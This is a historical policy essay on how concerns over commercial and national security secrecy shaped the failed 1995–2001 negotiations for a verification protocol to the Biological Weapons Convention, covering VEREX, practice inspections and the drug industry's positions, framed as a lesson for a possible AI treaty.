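# Commercial and security secrecy in the 2001 collapse of the Biological Weapons Convention protocol, and what it suggests for an AI treaty

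## A weapons ban without inspections, 1972 to 1994

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added legally binding requirements for reporting and on-site visits, and six and a half years of negotiation in Geneva ended without agreement. The United States argued that the draft would expose business and national security secrets without improving the detection of violations. The BWC still has no inspectors. The argument is relevant to any future AI treaty, because checking compliance could also mean sending outsiders into private companies and secret government projects.

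### What the treaty forbids

The BWC entered into force in 1975. Its first article bans microbes and toxins (poisons that living things make) when the kind or amount a state holds has no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification. It also bans weapons and equipment for using them in war. The treaty does not list forbidden microbes or machines, and Jonathan Tucker (1998) explained in *Strengthening the BWC* why such a list would not work. Drug companies grow dangerous pathogens to make vaccines, doctors treat neurological disease with botulinum toxin, and biodefense (protection against biological weapons) requires some handling of the agents themselves. Whether an activity is banned therefore depends on its purpose, a rule that arms control specialists call the general-purpose criterion. The rule also covers organisms that did not exist in 1972, so a state cannot escape the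 ban by engineering a new one.

This wording makes it hard to judge a particular plant. A factory that makes vaccine against botulinum toxin first has to produce a large quantity of the toxin, which workers inactivate with formaldehyde solution only late in the process. Until then, a vaccine plant and a weapons plant could be doing the same thing, and an inspector would have to decide what the staff meant to do next.

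The equipment is as ambiguous as the material, because the tanks that grow biological agents also grow vaccines, antibiotics, vitamins, animal feed supplements, beer and yogurt. Equipment, organisms or knowledge that serve both peaceful and hostile purposes are called "dual use". Quantity is little help either. A chemical arsenal takes tons of material from a large plant, but a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria make a militarily effective weapon, and by Tucker's account a 50-liter fermenter running continuously could yield a deadly arsenal within weeks. A later overview by Tucker, *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, adds that advanced drug plants routinely flush their tanks and pipes with hot water and germ-killing chemicals, which could remove every trace of a weapons agent in a few hours.

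Russia later concluded that the ban was too vague for inspectors to apply, and asked for precise definitions of banned agents and quantities. Most other governments refused, arguing that any list would be incomplete and that a violator could exploit whatever it left out. Both sides had a point. The disagreement came from the treaty's first article, whose broad wording closes loopholes but gives inspectors no clear line between what is allowed and what is banned.

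### The Soviet and Iraqi programs

For its first two decades the BWC relied almost entirely on its members' word. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, held a veto. In 1979, when the Soviet Union was already a party to the treaty, anthrax bacteria escaped from a secret military institute in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and caused an outbreak among residents. The Security Council could order an investigation under the BWC, but as Tucker noted, it had never done so as of 1998.

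The second case, Iraq, tested what inspectors with wide powers could do. Iraq produced biological bombs and missile warheads before the 1991 Gulf War, and after its defeat the Security Council sent in a special commission with the right to go anywhere at any time. The commission's inspectors found no filled munitions, and critics took this as proof that biological inspections do not work. Supporters pointed out that the inspectors had audited records and found 17 tons of imported bacterial growth medium that Iraq could not account for, and had exposed a series of cover stories by interviewing officials. The supporters seem to have the stronger argument. The evidence was circumstantial but strong, and the methods that produced it do not depend on finding the microbes themselves. How far this lesson applies elsewhere is less clear, because Iraq accepted the inspectors as a defeated country,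 and no government would accept the same terms voluntarily.

The one existing remedy was an exchange of information about biological activities, which the treaty's members agreed to in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts or suspicion", according to a contemporary account, *Second Treaty Review Conference calls for measures to strengthen biological weapons ban*. They extended the scheme in 1991, but it was voluntary, and no outsider had the right to check a country's report against the laboratory it described. Participation was so patchy that the UN General Assembly's 1994 resolution on the treaty again called on every party to take part. The underlying problem was the treaty's "complete lack of verification provisions", in the words of *Biological Weapons Convention* (1994), a fact sheet on the Federation of American Scientists website.

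### Twenty-one candidate measures

In September 1991 the members set up a group of government experts, soon known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), led by the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth. The group was asked to identify, from a strictly scientific and technical standpoint, measures that could determine whether a state was developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

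The members also gave VEREX six criteria for judging measures. Three concerned effectiveness: how much good information a measure would provide, whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, and whether it could settle doubts about compliance. The other three concerned cost and side effects, and the last was a measure's effect on scientific research, industry and the confidentiality of companies' proprietary information. Commercial secrecy was on the agenda from the start, years before the drug industry had a formal position on a protocol.

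*The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) gives the final list of 21 measures. Graham Pearson had been a British expert at the VEREX meetings and a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defense establishment. Twelve of the measures are off-site, including surveys of scientific publications, declarations, satellite and aircraft surveillance, and sampling near a facility. The other nine require people or instruments on the premises: interviews, visual inspection, identification of key equipment, audits of records, sampling, medical examination of staff, continuous monitoring by instruments or resident personnel, and exchange visits between scientists.

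VEREX's *Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts to Identify and Examine Potential Verification Measures* (1993) shows that the measures did poorly when taken one at a time. Satellites had little chance of detecting a violation, because the experts knew of no distinctive outward sign of microbiological work. Samples taken outside a facility would probably miss anything relevant, and carried a high risk of both false alarms and false reassurance. Declarations needed little equipment and gave a useful baseline, though their cost would depend on what states had to report. No state was likely to declare a weapons program, but if a government left out a facility that others already knew about, the omission would be a reason to ask questions.

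VEREX then examined five sample combinations of measures. It found that a combination generally has the summed strengths and weaknesses of its parts, though the parts sometimes work better or worse together than that. The experts most often proposed combining declarations with other measures, usually with on-site inspection. One of the group's rapporteurs, whom Pearson quotes, explained how other measures could make an audit more useful. Combined with interviews, visual inspection, sampling and what the inspectors already knew from declarations, an audit could help them form a picture of normal activity at a site and then judge whether everything there was consistent with it.

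The group's final conclusion, adopted by consensus, was that the measures could be "useful to varying degrees in enhancing confidence, through increased transparency". No single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but some combinations could improve the odds of telling forbidden from permitted work. This was a modest finding. The experts did not design a verification system, and they said that their combinations were not a proposal for one. They also found it difficult to assess accurately how feasible and effective all 21 measures would be. They left agreed lists of agents for later, along with the protection of companies' proprietary information, which in their view needed more work "consistent with the effective verification needs of the BWC". VEREX gave governments a technical case for starting to negotiate.

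### The Ad Hoc Group's mandate

A majority of the treaty's members asked for a Special Conference on the report, which opened in Geneva on September 19, 1994, with Tóth presiding. Germany, speaking for the European Union, said the aim was to give the treaty new means of verification, to the standard of other recent arms control agreements. The EU proposed information visits to declared sites, short-notice inspections and investigations of alleged use, and Australia wanted much the same. Brazil wanted to limit routine inspections to the most sensitive sites and add friendlier "validation visits" to help governments improve their declarations.

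The Clinton administration had the more limited aim of a binding protocol that would make activities with potential weapons uses more transparent. The American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the conference that the measures should set an official benchmark for spotting discrepancies and seeking clarification. Mahley also delivered the American rejection of the protocol seven years later.

The compromise created the Ad Hoc Group, the body of BWC member states that negotiated the protocol from 1995 to 2001. Its mandate, partly reprinted in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024), was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures" and to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. The measures had to cover all relevant facilities and be reliable, cost-effective and non-discriminatory. They also had to be "as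 non-intrusive as possible, consistent with the effective implementation of the system". Nobody in 1994 said how to balance non-intrusiveness against effectiveness, and much of the negotiation that followed was about this.

The BWC Special Conference's *Summary Record of the 8th Meeting* (1994) reports that at the closing meeting on October 1, the Nigerian delegate objected that the text left out an agreed rule that the new group would make its decisions by consensus. Tóth answered that the group would adopt its rules of procedure and its report by consensus, which he thought was a sufficient guarantee. In practice, this meant that one government could block the result. The mandate has outlasted the talks. A newer body, the BWC Working Group, now discusses how to strengthen the treaty, and its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) includes a paragraph to the effect that the group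 does not replace or change the 1994 mandate.

The phrase "possible verification measures" covered two different purposes, verifying compliance and adding transparency. Verifying compliance means judging, with a stated level of confidence, whether a state is keeping its promise. Adding transparency means getting more information about, and more access to, the places where cheating could happen, so that a cheat has more to hide and more chances to make a mistake. Tucker describes the eventual protocol as a transparency measure, which its negotiators never expected to detect violations as reliably as the nuclear and chemical treaties do. Dando and Whitby, who worked on a University of Bradford project that supplied papers to the negotiators, cite the project's view that the aim was never a "verification" protocol. That is a fair description of the finished draft, but it oversimplifies the history,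 since the EU had explicitly asked for verification. The difference matters because a visit to a vaccine plant can fail as verification but succeed as transparency, so a government could condemn or defend the protocol by choosing which standard to apply.

### The export-control dispute

The negotiators were also divided over export controls. Since the mid-1980s, the Australia Group, an informal club that had 30 mostly industrialized members by 1998, has coordinated its members' controls on materials and equipment that could be used for chemical or biological weapons, from pathogens to fermenters and freeze-dryers. The BWC forbids its members to help others acquire biological weapons, and the Western states saw the controls as a way to honor that duty. But the treaty also promises the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. India, Iran, Pakistan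 and China argued that countries which had joined the BWC, especially those that accepted inspections, should no longer face such barriers. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported that some non-members saw the club as rich states dictating to developing ones. India proposed free trade among treaty members based on an end-user certificate. The Western states refused to give up the controls, and the dispute lasted throughout the negotiations.

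### The tools and the two kinds of secret

The Ad Hoc Group's debates revolved around a handful of tools. The first is the declaration, a state's required annual report on listed facilities and activities, such as laboratories that handle hazardous microbes or sites with certain aerosol test chambers. Three kinds of on-site check could follow:

- A transparency visit goes to a declared facility that the inspecting organization has picked at random, and accuses nobody of anything. Papers from the 1990s call it a random visit.
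- A clarification visit settles a question about what a state declared or left out.
- A challenge investigation follows a formal allegation that a state has broken the BWC. It can examine a suspect facility, an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease.

The negotiators also had to decide how a challenge investigation would start. Under a "red-light" rule, the investigation goes ahead unless a governing council votes to stop it. Under a "green-light" rule, it goes ahead only if the council votes to allow it. The red-light rule favors catching cheats over protecting the innocent from harassment, and the green-light rule does the reverse.

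All of these tools could expose two kinds of secrets. Confidential business information, which VEREX called "commercial proprietary information", means trade secrets and other commercial facts whose disclosure would harm a company. In a drug company it might be a production process or the microbe that makes the product. Tucker reported that the DNA sequences in the engineered organism that produces human insulin had been valued at more than $1 billion. A company could lose its business in such a product if an inspector took a sample of the organism.

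The other kind is national security information. Some of it concerns biodefense, since describing the threats a country's vaccines and detectors can handle also reveals the ones they cannot. Some is unrelated to biology, because American defense laboratories house many sensitive projects and a visitor to one building may learn something about the work next door. A government owns these secrets and may choose to reveal some of them in exchange for a treaty, but when it opens a drug plant to inspectors, the company bears the loss. Arms control treaties also bind their members equally, so Washington had to be willing to open its own companies and laboratories to any inspection it wanted in Russia or Iran.

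The negotiators' main answer was managed access, a set of rules borrowed from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The host negotiates with the inspectors over how much they may see. Managers may switch off computers, lock up documents, cover equipment or specify where the inspectors take samples. In exchange, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the inspectors' question some other way. That obligation matters most, because a cover can hide a weapons project as well as a trade secret. Pakistan wanted to go further and close some zones to inspectors altogether. Others thought that managed access already gave enough protection. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had begun to try out inspections at real plants before VEREX finished its work.

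## Practice inspections and what they showed, 1992 to 2001

Practice inspections could settle part of the dispute over visits. A government could send a team to a working vaccine plant to try the measures VEREX had listed, then check whether the team had learned anything about compliance and whether the company had lost any secrets. Britain did this at four sites. British and American officials also visited Russian facilities they suspected of illegal work, and the United States ran some tests at home, though never an official one at a drug company. The results are fairly encouraging on both questions, but most come from hosts with no illegal work to hide.

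### Four British plants

Britain presented its results to the Special Conference in September 1994 in a three-page paper, *United Kingdom BTWC Practice Compliance Inspection (PCI) Programme* (1994). (BTWC is another abbreviation for the BWC.) The teams had inspected biotechnology, pharmaceutical and vaccine plants, but the paper does not name the plants or describe the teams. British officials were most interested in large, flexible plants that could handle pathogens and whose owners had a lot of commercial information to protect. A cheat could most easily misuse such plants, and their owners have the most to lose from a visit.

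The plants could give inspectors considerable access to most of their buildings. The British expected operators to close some areas, not only to protect secrets but also for health and safety and to follow the hygiene rules that keep medicines free of contamination. Where inspectors could not enter, the plant's documents became crucial. The British found no insurmountable obstacle to showing inspectors records, and few problems in arranging interviews with staff.

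The inspectors judged compliance by checking whether all this evidence was consistent and made technical and commercial sense, across as much of the site's work as possible. A plant's purchases of growth medium, for example, should fit its production records, and its equipment should suit the products it sells. The inspectors became much more confident when the explanations were consistent. The British concluded that a team with sufficient access could be confident that a site was hiding no illegal activity. They also found that any single measure had little or no value by itself. VEREX had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, in milder terms.

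These four inspections could not show how the method would work at a plant that was breaking the rules. The British reported no staged violation, so presumably nothing illegal was going on at any of the plants, and a team that always said so would have been right all four times. The trials do suggest that an honest company can demonstrate its honesty. The officials also judged that signs of a violation are detectable, even though unambiguous proof is hard to get. That may be true, but these inspections could not confirm it.

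A guilty host would also behave differently, as Edward Lacey, a State Department official responsible for verification, argued at a congressional hearing in July 2001. He said a violator could explain away suspicious equipment as dual use and, as a last resort, invoke managed access to keep inspectors away from incriminating evidence (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002). The British had a partial answer, which was to base their confidence on how much access a site gave. A host who refused a great deal would get an inconclusive report rather than a clean one, and governments would have to decide how to interpret it.

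The United Kingdom reported that commercial confidentiality created almost no insurmountable obstacles to an effective inspection. Inspectors' requests occasionally conflicted with a company's secrets, but only in a fairly small number of areas, which differed from plant to plant, and the inspectors could usually get their answer indirectly. It was harder to manage the risk that separately harmless facts could together reveal something commercially sensitive, which an escort could miss by judging each request on its own.

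Companies that identified their sensitive areas and data in advance, and planned how to manage access to them, could cut the risk substantially, though not to zero. Biotechnology companies had most reason to fear losing samples, which could contain their engineered organisms. The officials suggested analyzing all samples on site so that none would leave. Inspectors could carry portable kits that test for particular weapons agents almost immediately, and the host's laboratory could identify anything else.

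The British described the risk of disclosure and reported no actual leak. But their paper is a government summary and includes no separate comment from the four companies, which were best placed to know what they had disclosed. The most serious practical burden was usually the time that senior managers had to spend on the inspectors.

Britain later tried a milder kind of visit with Brazil, a joint practice "non-challenge" visit, which involves no accusation. The two countries reported on it in July 1996. According to Pearson's *Visits* (1999), it demonstrated the benefit of letting the host extend a visit by a few days to get technical information and advice. By 1999 a group of mostly developing countries had proposed such extensions, of up to three days, for random visits under the protocol. This benefit could persuade governments to accept visits, but it has no bearing on whether visits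 would catch violators.

### Visits to Russian sites

A few visits in the same period did involve a host with something to hide. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, traced their origin to a defector who reached Britain in 1989 and exposed a Soviet weapons program much larger than outsiders had suspected. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the violation in early 1992 and banned such work by decree in April. The British and American governments did not believe the work had stopped. In September 1992 the three countries agreed to exchange information and visit each other's sites, an arrangement known as the Trilateral process.

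Tony Lloyd, a British minister, later told the UK Parliament that British and American officials had visited four Russian facilities, on trips in October 1993 and January 1994. Russian officials then visited three American facilities in February and early March 1994, and one British facility later in March. Lloyd refused to name the sites, citing the terms of the agreement and the rules that protect commercial confidences. Because companies and governments kept even the names of the sites secret, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the visits harmed anyone.

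More is known about what the visitors to Russia learned. Leitenberg, relying on a *Washington Post* report, wrote that they found a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose", linked to the Russian military and still largely intact. These sites failed the British test of commercial plausibility because the size and layout of their buildings, unlike those of an honest vaccine plant, did not fit a commercial business.

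The finding did not prove that Russia was still developing weapons. American officials said in April 1994 that they had evidence of a continuing offensive program, but according to Leitenberg the two governments' suspicions rested largely on two more defectors, who had left Russia in 1992 and 1993. This makes it difficult to separate what the visits contributed from what the visitors already knew. Lacey concluded that only national intelligence can detect cheating on the BWC. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador who testified at the same hearing, thought that intelligence and inspections would reinforce each other, since a defector's report could prompt a request for an inspection. The Russian case fits Leonard's view better, because the defectors made the visits possible and the visits added evidence about the buildings.

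Leonard also recalled that when UN inspectors asked about Iraq's huge surplus of growth medium, Iraqi officials answered that somebody had mistakenly added a zero to the purchase order, so Iraq received ten times what it needed. The explanation was so weak that it counted against Iraq.

In Russia, the Trilateral visits reached only nominally civilian laboratories, and the Defense Ministry's own biological sites stayed closed. A joint working group met in London and Moscow in 1994 and discussed a "rules of the road" document for visits to military sites. Russia agreed in principle in May 1995 to open them, and the first visits were due that August, but by May 1996 none had taken place. The obstacle here was military rather than commercial secrecy, and the United States and Britain could not overcome it even with a cooperative president in Moscow and a written agreement.

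### The American tests

American officials who tested inspection methods at home came away with a much lower opinion of them, at least by one participant's account. Alan Zelicoff, a physician and physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, advised the American delegation on technical matters through the 1990s. He told senators in March 2002 that American tests had shown most of the proposed measures to be "worse than worthless" (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Reducing the Threat of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, 2002). He thought the data were so ambiguous that they would confuse governments and make them less confident that others were complying.

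Visits could leave governments knowing less than before, which is a stronger objection than the usual one, that inspectors would miss things. A team might find a fermenter larger than a plant seems to need, for an innocent reason that the company cannot easily document. The visit would then leave an honest firm under suspicion. If this happened at many sites, a real violation would no longer stand out.

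Readers cannot check Zelicoff's conclusion, because the statement names no sites, does not describe what the inspectors did, and gives no examples of the ambiguous data. Zelicoff was also recommending an alternative, a disease-outbreak reporting network that Sandia had developed. The conclusion could still be right, and Zelicoff had a close view of the negotiations. But the British had published at least an outline of their reasoning, and Zelicoff's brief summary cannot outweigh it.

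The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem. The British agreed that single measures were nearly useless and that evidence of a violation would usually be ambiguous. They were optimistic about in-depth inspections, in which a team could compare records, interviews and equipment across a whole site. If the American tests tried measures one at a time, or in shorter and shallower visits, both sides could be right. Zelicoff did not say whether they did.

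Other testimony suggests that the American program was small. Amy Smithson (2002), who directed work on chemical and biological weapons at the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, told another Senate committee about experts who had taken part in "the two US trial BWC inspections". These may be the tests Zelicoff meant.

### No official trial at a drug company

Neither of the two American trials took place in the pharmaceutical industry, whose secrets were in dispute. At the July 2001 hearing Dennis Kucinich, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, whether anyone had inspected a US drug company. Mahley answered that the US government had held no official practice inspections at pharmaceutical firms. He explained that the government would have to publish what it learned, so information from a company that volunteered as a model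 would reach its competitors. American firms were "very, very leery" of this, and Mahley thought they were right to be.

The explanation is reasonable, but Britain avoided the problem by publishing general conclusions and withholding the names of the plants. The objection would also apply less strongly to the treaty itself. A trial is useful only if its results persuade people outside the company, whereas the international civil servants carrying out the protocol's visits would not need to publish a plant's secrets. Companies could still worry that an inspector might pass secrets on, and a trial would have been one way to find out how justified that worry was.

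Smithson pointed out that Congress had required field trials of monitoring methods in Public Law 106-113, and that PhRMA, the drug industry's main association, had offered expert technical help long before. Yet as of February 2002 there had been no trials in industry. Smithson called on both the companies and the government to make a good-faith effort.

Without such trials, the best American evidence about leaks came from chemical weapons inspections. Susan Koch of the Defense Department gave the figures at a September 2000 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, its inspectors had carried out 270 activities at Defense Department sites. About 160 of these were tours of three to six weeks by resident monitors at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Most of the rest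 were inspections of former production plants and storage depots. Koch knew of no case in which sensitive information had escaped, by accident or otherwise. The department had spent about $26 million supporting the inspections in their first two years, less than it might have expected.

This is a much larger sample than four British plants, and it counts against the idea that international inspectors routinely leak secrets. But the sites belonged to the government and mostly held old weapons, so inspectors had few commercial secrets to steal, and a successful theft could have gone undetected. At the start of the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, raised the most important difference, which was the commercial value of a single organism. Mahley said in 2001 that precautions could reduce the risk of disclosure but never eliminate it, a conclusion the British had reached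 seven years earlier.

### "House of Cards"

The Stimson Center (2001) had no trials to draw on, so it consulted 35 experts for its report *House of Cards*, published in May 2001, shortly before the United States rejected the protocol. It divided them into four groups: researchers from universities and institutes, scientists from drug and biotechnology companies, defense contractors, and veterans of inspections. Each group discussed separately how to monitor the treaty. The academic and industry groups designed methods for their own kinds of workplace, and the report compared the groups' ideas with the draft protocol.

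The experts were looking for techniques that would give good results without exposing business or national security secrets, and their views were closer to the negotiators' than the public dispute would suggest. According to Smithson's summary, they thought the draft contained most of the right tools, and the academic and industry groups proposed something very similar to managed access.

Smithson's testimony suggests that a competent team might notice safety precautions that were wrong for a supposed drug plant's product, or an odd layout of production equipment and waste treatment. A plant might also lack the steps that should follow production, whatever it claimed to be making. Recognizing these clues requires knowing how a normal plant works, so the advice of industry scientists was useful.

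The experts' main complaint was that the draft's visits were too small, with four inspectors for two days when nobody had made an accusation. Steven Projan, who directed antibacterial research at the drug company Wyeth-Ayerst, said that such a team "couldn't even get through to all of the bathrooms at my facility". All the experts agreed that inspectors must be able to tell honest sites from dishonest ones without leaving everybody under suspicion. The academic and industry experts believed this was possible, but only after significant changes to the technical details.

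This complaint complicates the claim that commercial secrecy made visits unworkable. Company scientists had an interest in keeping inspectors out, yet they asked for larger teams and longer visits, because an honest company gains nothing from an inspection too brief to clear it. A short visit takes little of managers' time and exposes few secrets, but it is also the most likely to produce the ambiguous results that Zelicoff described. The negotiators faced this problem because the Ad Hoc Group's mandate was to be both effective and as non-intrusive as possible. The Stimson experts thought the negotiators had gone too far toward non-intrusiveness.

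*House of Cards* records only the opinions of thirty-five people, chosen by one institute, about what would probably work. The drug company scientists among them were not speaking for their industry. The experts understood these limits and asked for more research and field trials. In its summary, *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol*, the center warned that adopting a protocol before anyone knew whether its methods worked could weaken the ban, and that sound techniques mattered more than any deadline. Smithson supported the American decision to reject the draft on these grounds, but continued to argue that random visits would be worthwhile if trials showed that they produced meaningful results at a bearable cost.

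Leonard disagreed about what would be lost by waiting. He conceded that no protocol could detect cheating with high confidence, but argued that a government planning a weapons program would probably overestimate what inspectors could find, so even a weak system might deter it. Field trials could not have settled this disagreement, because a visit to a cooperative company does not show what a hostile government fears. They could have shown how many inspectors a visit needs, how long it should last and what a company loses by it. In November 2004, industry scientists working with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington institute, were still drawing up plans for such trials (CSIS 2004).

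## The drug industry and the federal agencies form a position, 1995 to 2000

American drug companies had hosted no official practice inspection by 2001, but they decided early which inspections they would accept. Their association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), set its terms in May 1996, twenty months before the federal government had a position. PhRMA accepted the idea of a protocol, including reports on its members' plants and investigations of suspected violators. It objected to inspections that were not prompted by an accusation, and much of the argument in Washington over the next four years was about these inspections.

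### What the companies feared to lose

A drug company's most valuable secret may be a living organism, such as an engineered microbe that carries the instructions for making a product in its DNA and copies itself. At the House Committee on Government Reform hearing in September 2000, Roger Majak, an assistant secretary of commerce, said that inspectors with a sample could reproduce a company's intellectual property in large quantities. He therefore considered sampling at biological plants "out of the question". Tucker did not say who had valued the insulin-producing microbe's DNA sequences at more than $1 billion, or how. The figure indicates the sums the industry had in mind, but it is not a measured loss.

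The layout of a plant can be a secret too. Mahley, the chief American negotiator, compared chemical and biological plants in written testimony for the same hearing, which the State Department's Washington File published as *Ambassador Mahley Gives Status Report on BWC Compliance Protocol* (2000). In a chemical plant, the valuable secrets are often the catalyst and the temperature, pressure and length of the reaction. The reaction happens inside an opaque vessel, so a company can protect these secrets by covering the computer screens and controlling the samples. In a biological plant, the secret may be the arrangement of the equipment or the growth medium, which are much harder to hide. But the Stimson Center's experts expected inspectors to look for odd arrangements of equipment, so a company that covered its production line would also be hiding evidence that could clear it.

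Some governments wanted companies to declare the exact number of fermenters in a plant. An industry source told Lisa Seachrist, a reporter for the newsletter *BioWorld Today*, that nobody could guarantee such a number on any given day. An honest company could therefore file an inaccurate report and have to explain it during a visit. Competitors could also use fermenter capacity to work out how much a plant was able to produce. The negotiators seem to have taken these problems seriously. Dando's briefing paper from late 1998, *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, reports that the draft forms of that July relied largely on yes-or-no answers and size ranges, and that the drafters meant to keep confidential information out of them.

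Companies also feared false accusations. Majak said that biological weapons work leaves no reliable signs, which made a mistaken finding much more likely than at a chemical plant. Mahley added that compliance depends largely on intent, so an accused company might have to prove that it had not done something. In a July 1998 position paper, PhRMA warned of damage to companies' reputations, the loss of proprietary information, and new regulatory expenses that would affect the price and supply of medicines.

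Smithson quoted that paper in *Do we need verification for the BWC and how could it look* (2011), an online debate organized by the BioWeapons Prevention Project, and thought the industry was exaggerating. Food and Drug Administration inspectors can already arrive at a drug plant without notice, search its records and stay as long as they need. Companies also receive visits from potential business partners, and know how to hide trade secrets from them. This is a good argument that drug plants can handle inspectors. It is weaker on espionage, because American regulators are bound by American law, while an international team could include people from countries with rival companies.

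The industry's one relevant experience was a February 1994 visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana, part of the Trilateral process. The State Department coordinated the visit poorly, and the companies became warier of international inspections.

### PhRMA's terms

On May 16, 1996, PhRMA's executive committee approved a statement that supported the goals of the BWC and noted that a protocol could help reduce the threat from biological weapons. A White Paper, which Tucker summarized, set out PhRMA's conditions, which would limit on-site inspections to challenge investigations. PhRMA argued that visits to declared plants had little chance of detecting or deterring a violation, and would cost companies money, expose their secrets and bring them bad publicity.

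The White Paper also proposed a strict green-light rule, under which an investigation could start only if three quarters of the governing council found probable cause and voted for it. This would stop a hostile government from using an accusation to harass or spy on a competitor, but it would also let a little over a quarter of the council block the investigation of a real violator. Tucker noted that the industry assumed probable cause would never arise at a legitimate commercial plant. PhRMA was therefore supporting investigations that it did not expect its members to undergo.

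PhRMA wanted the company to use managed access during any investigation and to have the final say on what was proprietary. It also wanted qualified inspectors acceptable to the host government. The demand for a final say is understandable, because a company knows best what its competitors would pay for. But the manager of a weapons plant would have the same right, limited only by the duty to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

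PhRMA did not present these terms as a refusal. Gillian Woollett, who handled the subject for PhRMA, insisted on due process and the presumption of innocence in her essay *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests in the Negotiation of a BWC Compliance Protocol* (Woollett, 1998). She also offered the negotiators technical help and warned that the companies would not support a poorly conceived protocol.

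In one respect the industry wanted a tougher system than the government did. Seachrist reported that the companies preferred to combine extensive declarations with surprise inspections. A country that suspected another would present its case to a tribunal without the suspect's knowledge, and if the tribunal agreed, inspectors would reach the site within hours. The Pentagon wanted enough time between notification and arrival to prepare a site. A plant can clean its tanks quickly, so surprise is the obvious safeguard, and the Pentagon's delay would give a violator the hours it needed. The industry could take the bolder position because it expected the surprise inspections to happen at other organizations' sites.

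### Three years without an American position

Like its predecessor, the Clinton administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the BWC. According to *The BWC Protocol* (2004), an article in *The Nonproliferation Review*, the administration still concluded that a protocol could deter violations by making biological work more open. Federal agencies then had to decide how much openness the United States itself could accept, and they could not agree.

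The Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted a less intrusive system, with no random visits and a requirement that a government have fairly strong evidence to start a challenge investigation. The White House's National Security Council staff wanted some kind of visits that didn't require an accusation and a lower standard of evidence for investigations, which would improve the chances of catching or deterring a cheat.

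Tucker's account shows that commercial secrecy was only part of the reason for the deadlock. The less intrusive system would protect biodefense work and unrelated military programs as well as confidential business information. PhRMA favored the same kind of system, but the Pentagon would probably have resisted random visits for its own reasons even if no drug company had complained.

For the first three years of the talks, the American delegation had no agreed instructions and could not circulate substantive policy papers in Geneva. Other governments kept writing, and by September 1997 the draft had grown to 253 pages. That month, representatives of the drug lobby PhRMA met National Security Council staff and pushed the government to negotiate, insisting that the United States adopt a position so that somebody would protect the industry's interests.

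British proposals showed why a passive delegation was a problem for the agencies too. In January 1998 Britain suggested that a declaration should describe nearby buildings on the same site, such as waste treatment plants, as well as the declared laboratory, to help inspectors on random visits. The United States objected strongly, to protect unrelated work at its defense laboratories.

A crisis with Iraq broke the deadlock in January 1998. The United States was preparing for war over Baghdad's defiance of UN weapons inspectors, and it was awkward for officials to warn about Iraqi biological weapons while having nothing to propose in Geneva. Defense Secretary William Cohen, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Commerce Secretary William Daley negotiated a compromise. The White House published it on January 27, and President Clinton announced it that evening in the State of the Union address.

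### The January 1998 proposals

The White House ruled out random visits. A country could invite inspectors to a declared site, and the site's officials would decide whether to accept the visit and how much to show. But every member would have to accept a "reasonable number" of clarification visits. A challenge investigation would need approval from a simple majority of the governing council.

The National Security Council staff got a compulsory visit that required no allegation. The three departments and PhRMA kept out random visits and won a green-light rule, though its threshold was much lower than the three quarters PhRMA wanted. The White House also promised to insist on managed access and on "strong provisions" to protect confidential business information and constitutional rights.

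PhRMA was still unhappy. Woollett told Tucker that an unfounded allegation could seriously damage a company's reputation, so a government should need a legitimate case before it could request a clarification visit. PhRMA also feared that hostile states would use such visits to harass companies, perhaps in retaliation for a challenge investigation. The White House had not consulted PhRMA while drafting the proposals. Tucker contrasted this with the chemical industry, which had advised American negotiators for years and gave the Chemical Weapons Convention its "unqualified support". He warned that the government's bad relationship with PhRMA could prevent the Senate from ratifying a protocol.

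Tucker may have overstated the importance of consultation. Mahley explained that chemical companies could hide their main secrets more easily, so they risked less. But consultation would have taken little effort, and the administration's next step made the mistrust worse.

### The dispute over clarification visits

On July 9, 1998, the last day of the summer session in Geneva, the American delegation submitted a discussion paper on clarification visits, too late for it to be translated for the whole group. On July 24 the presidents of PhRMA, the Biotechnology Industry Organization and the Animal Health Institute wrote to Daley, National Security Adviser Sandy Berger and Under Secretary of State John Holum. They asked the government to withdraw the paper before the next session and offered to help write a better one. According to Seachrist, they had heard nothing six weeks later, and the delegation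 went ahead in September.

The three presidents argued that a clarification visit amounted to an accusation. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown 2021), a set of slides by a Commerce Department treaty official, quotes a joint statement in which they called the visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would endanger companies' research and business without advancing the aims of the BWC. A visited company would get the bad press of an investigation, and a knowledgeable inspector could still learn something useful to a competitor.

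That spring, administration officials had told the industry that the United States needed clarification visits to defeat the European proposal for random ones. The industry considered random visits useless, because a plant with advance notice could flush its tanks with bleach. But the American paper did not specify that clarification visits would replace random visits, and the companies feared they would end up with both. Their fear was reasonable, because the European governments wanted both.

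The industry also objected that companies would declare as little as possible if a detail in a declaration could bring inspectors to their sites. This objection was less convincing, because an omission could also lead to a clarification visit, and following up on omissions was one of the main uses of these visits in the American proposal.

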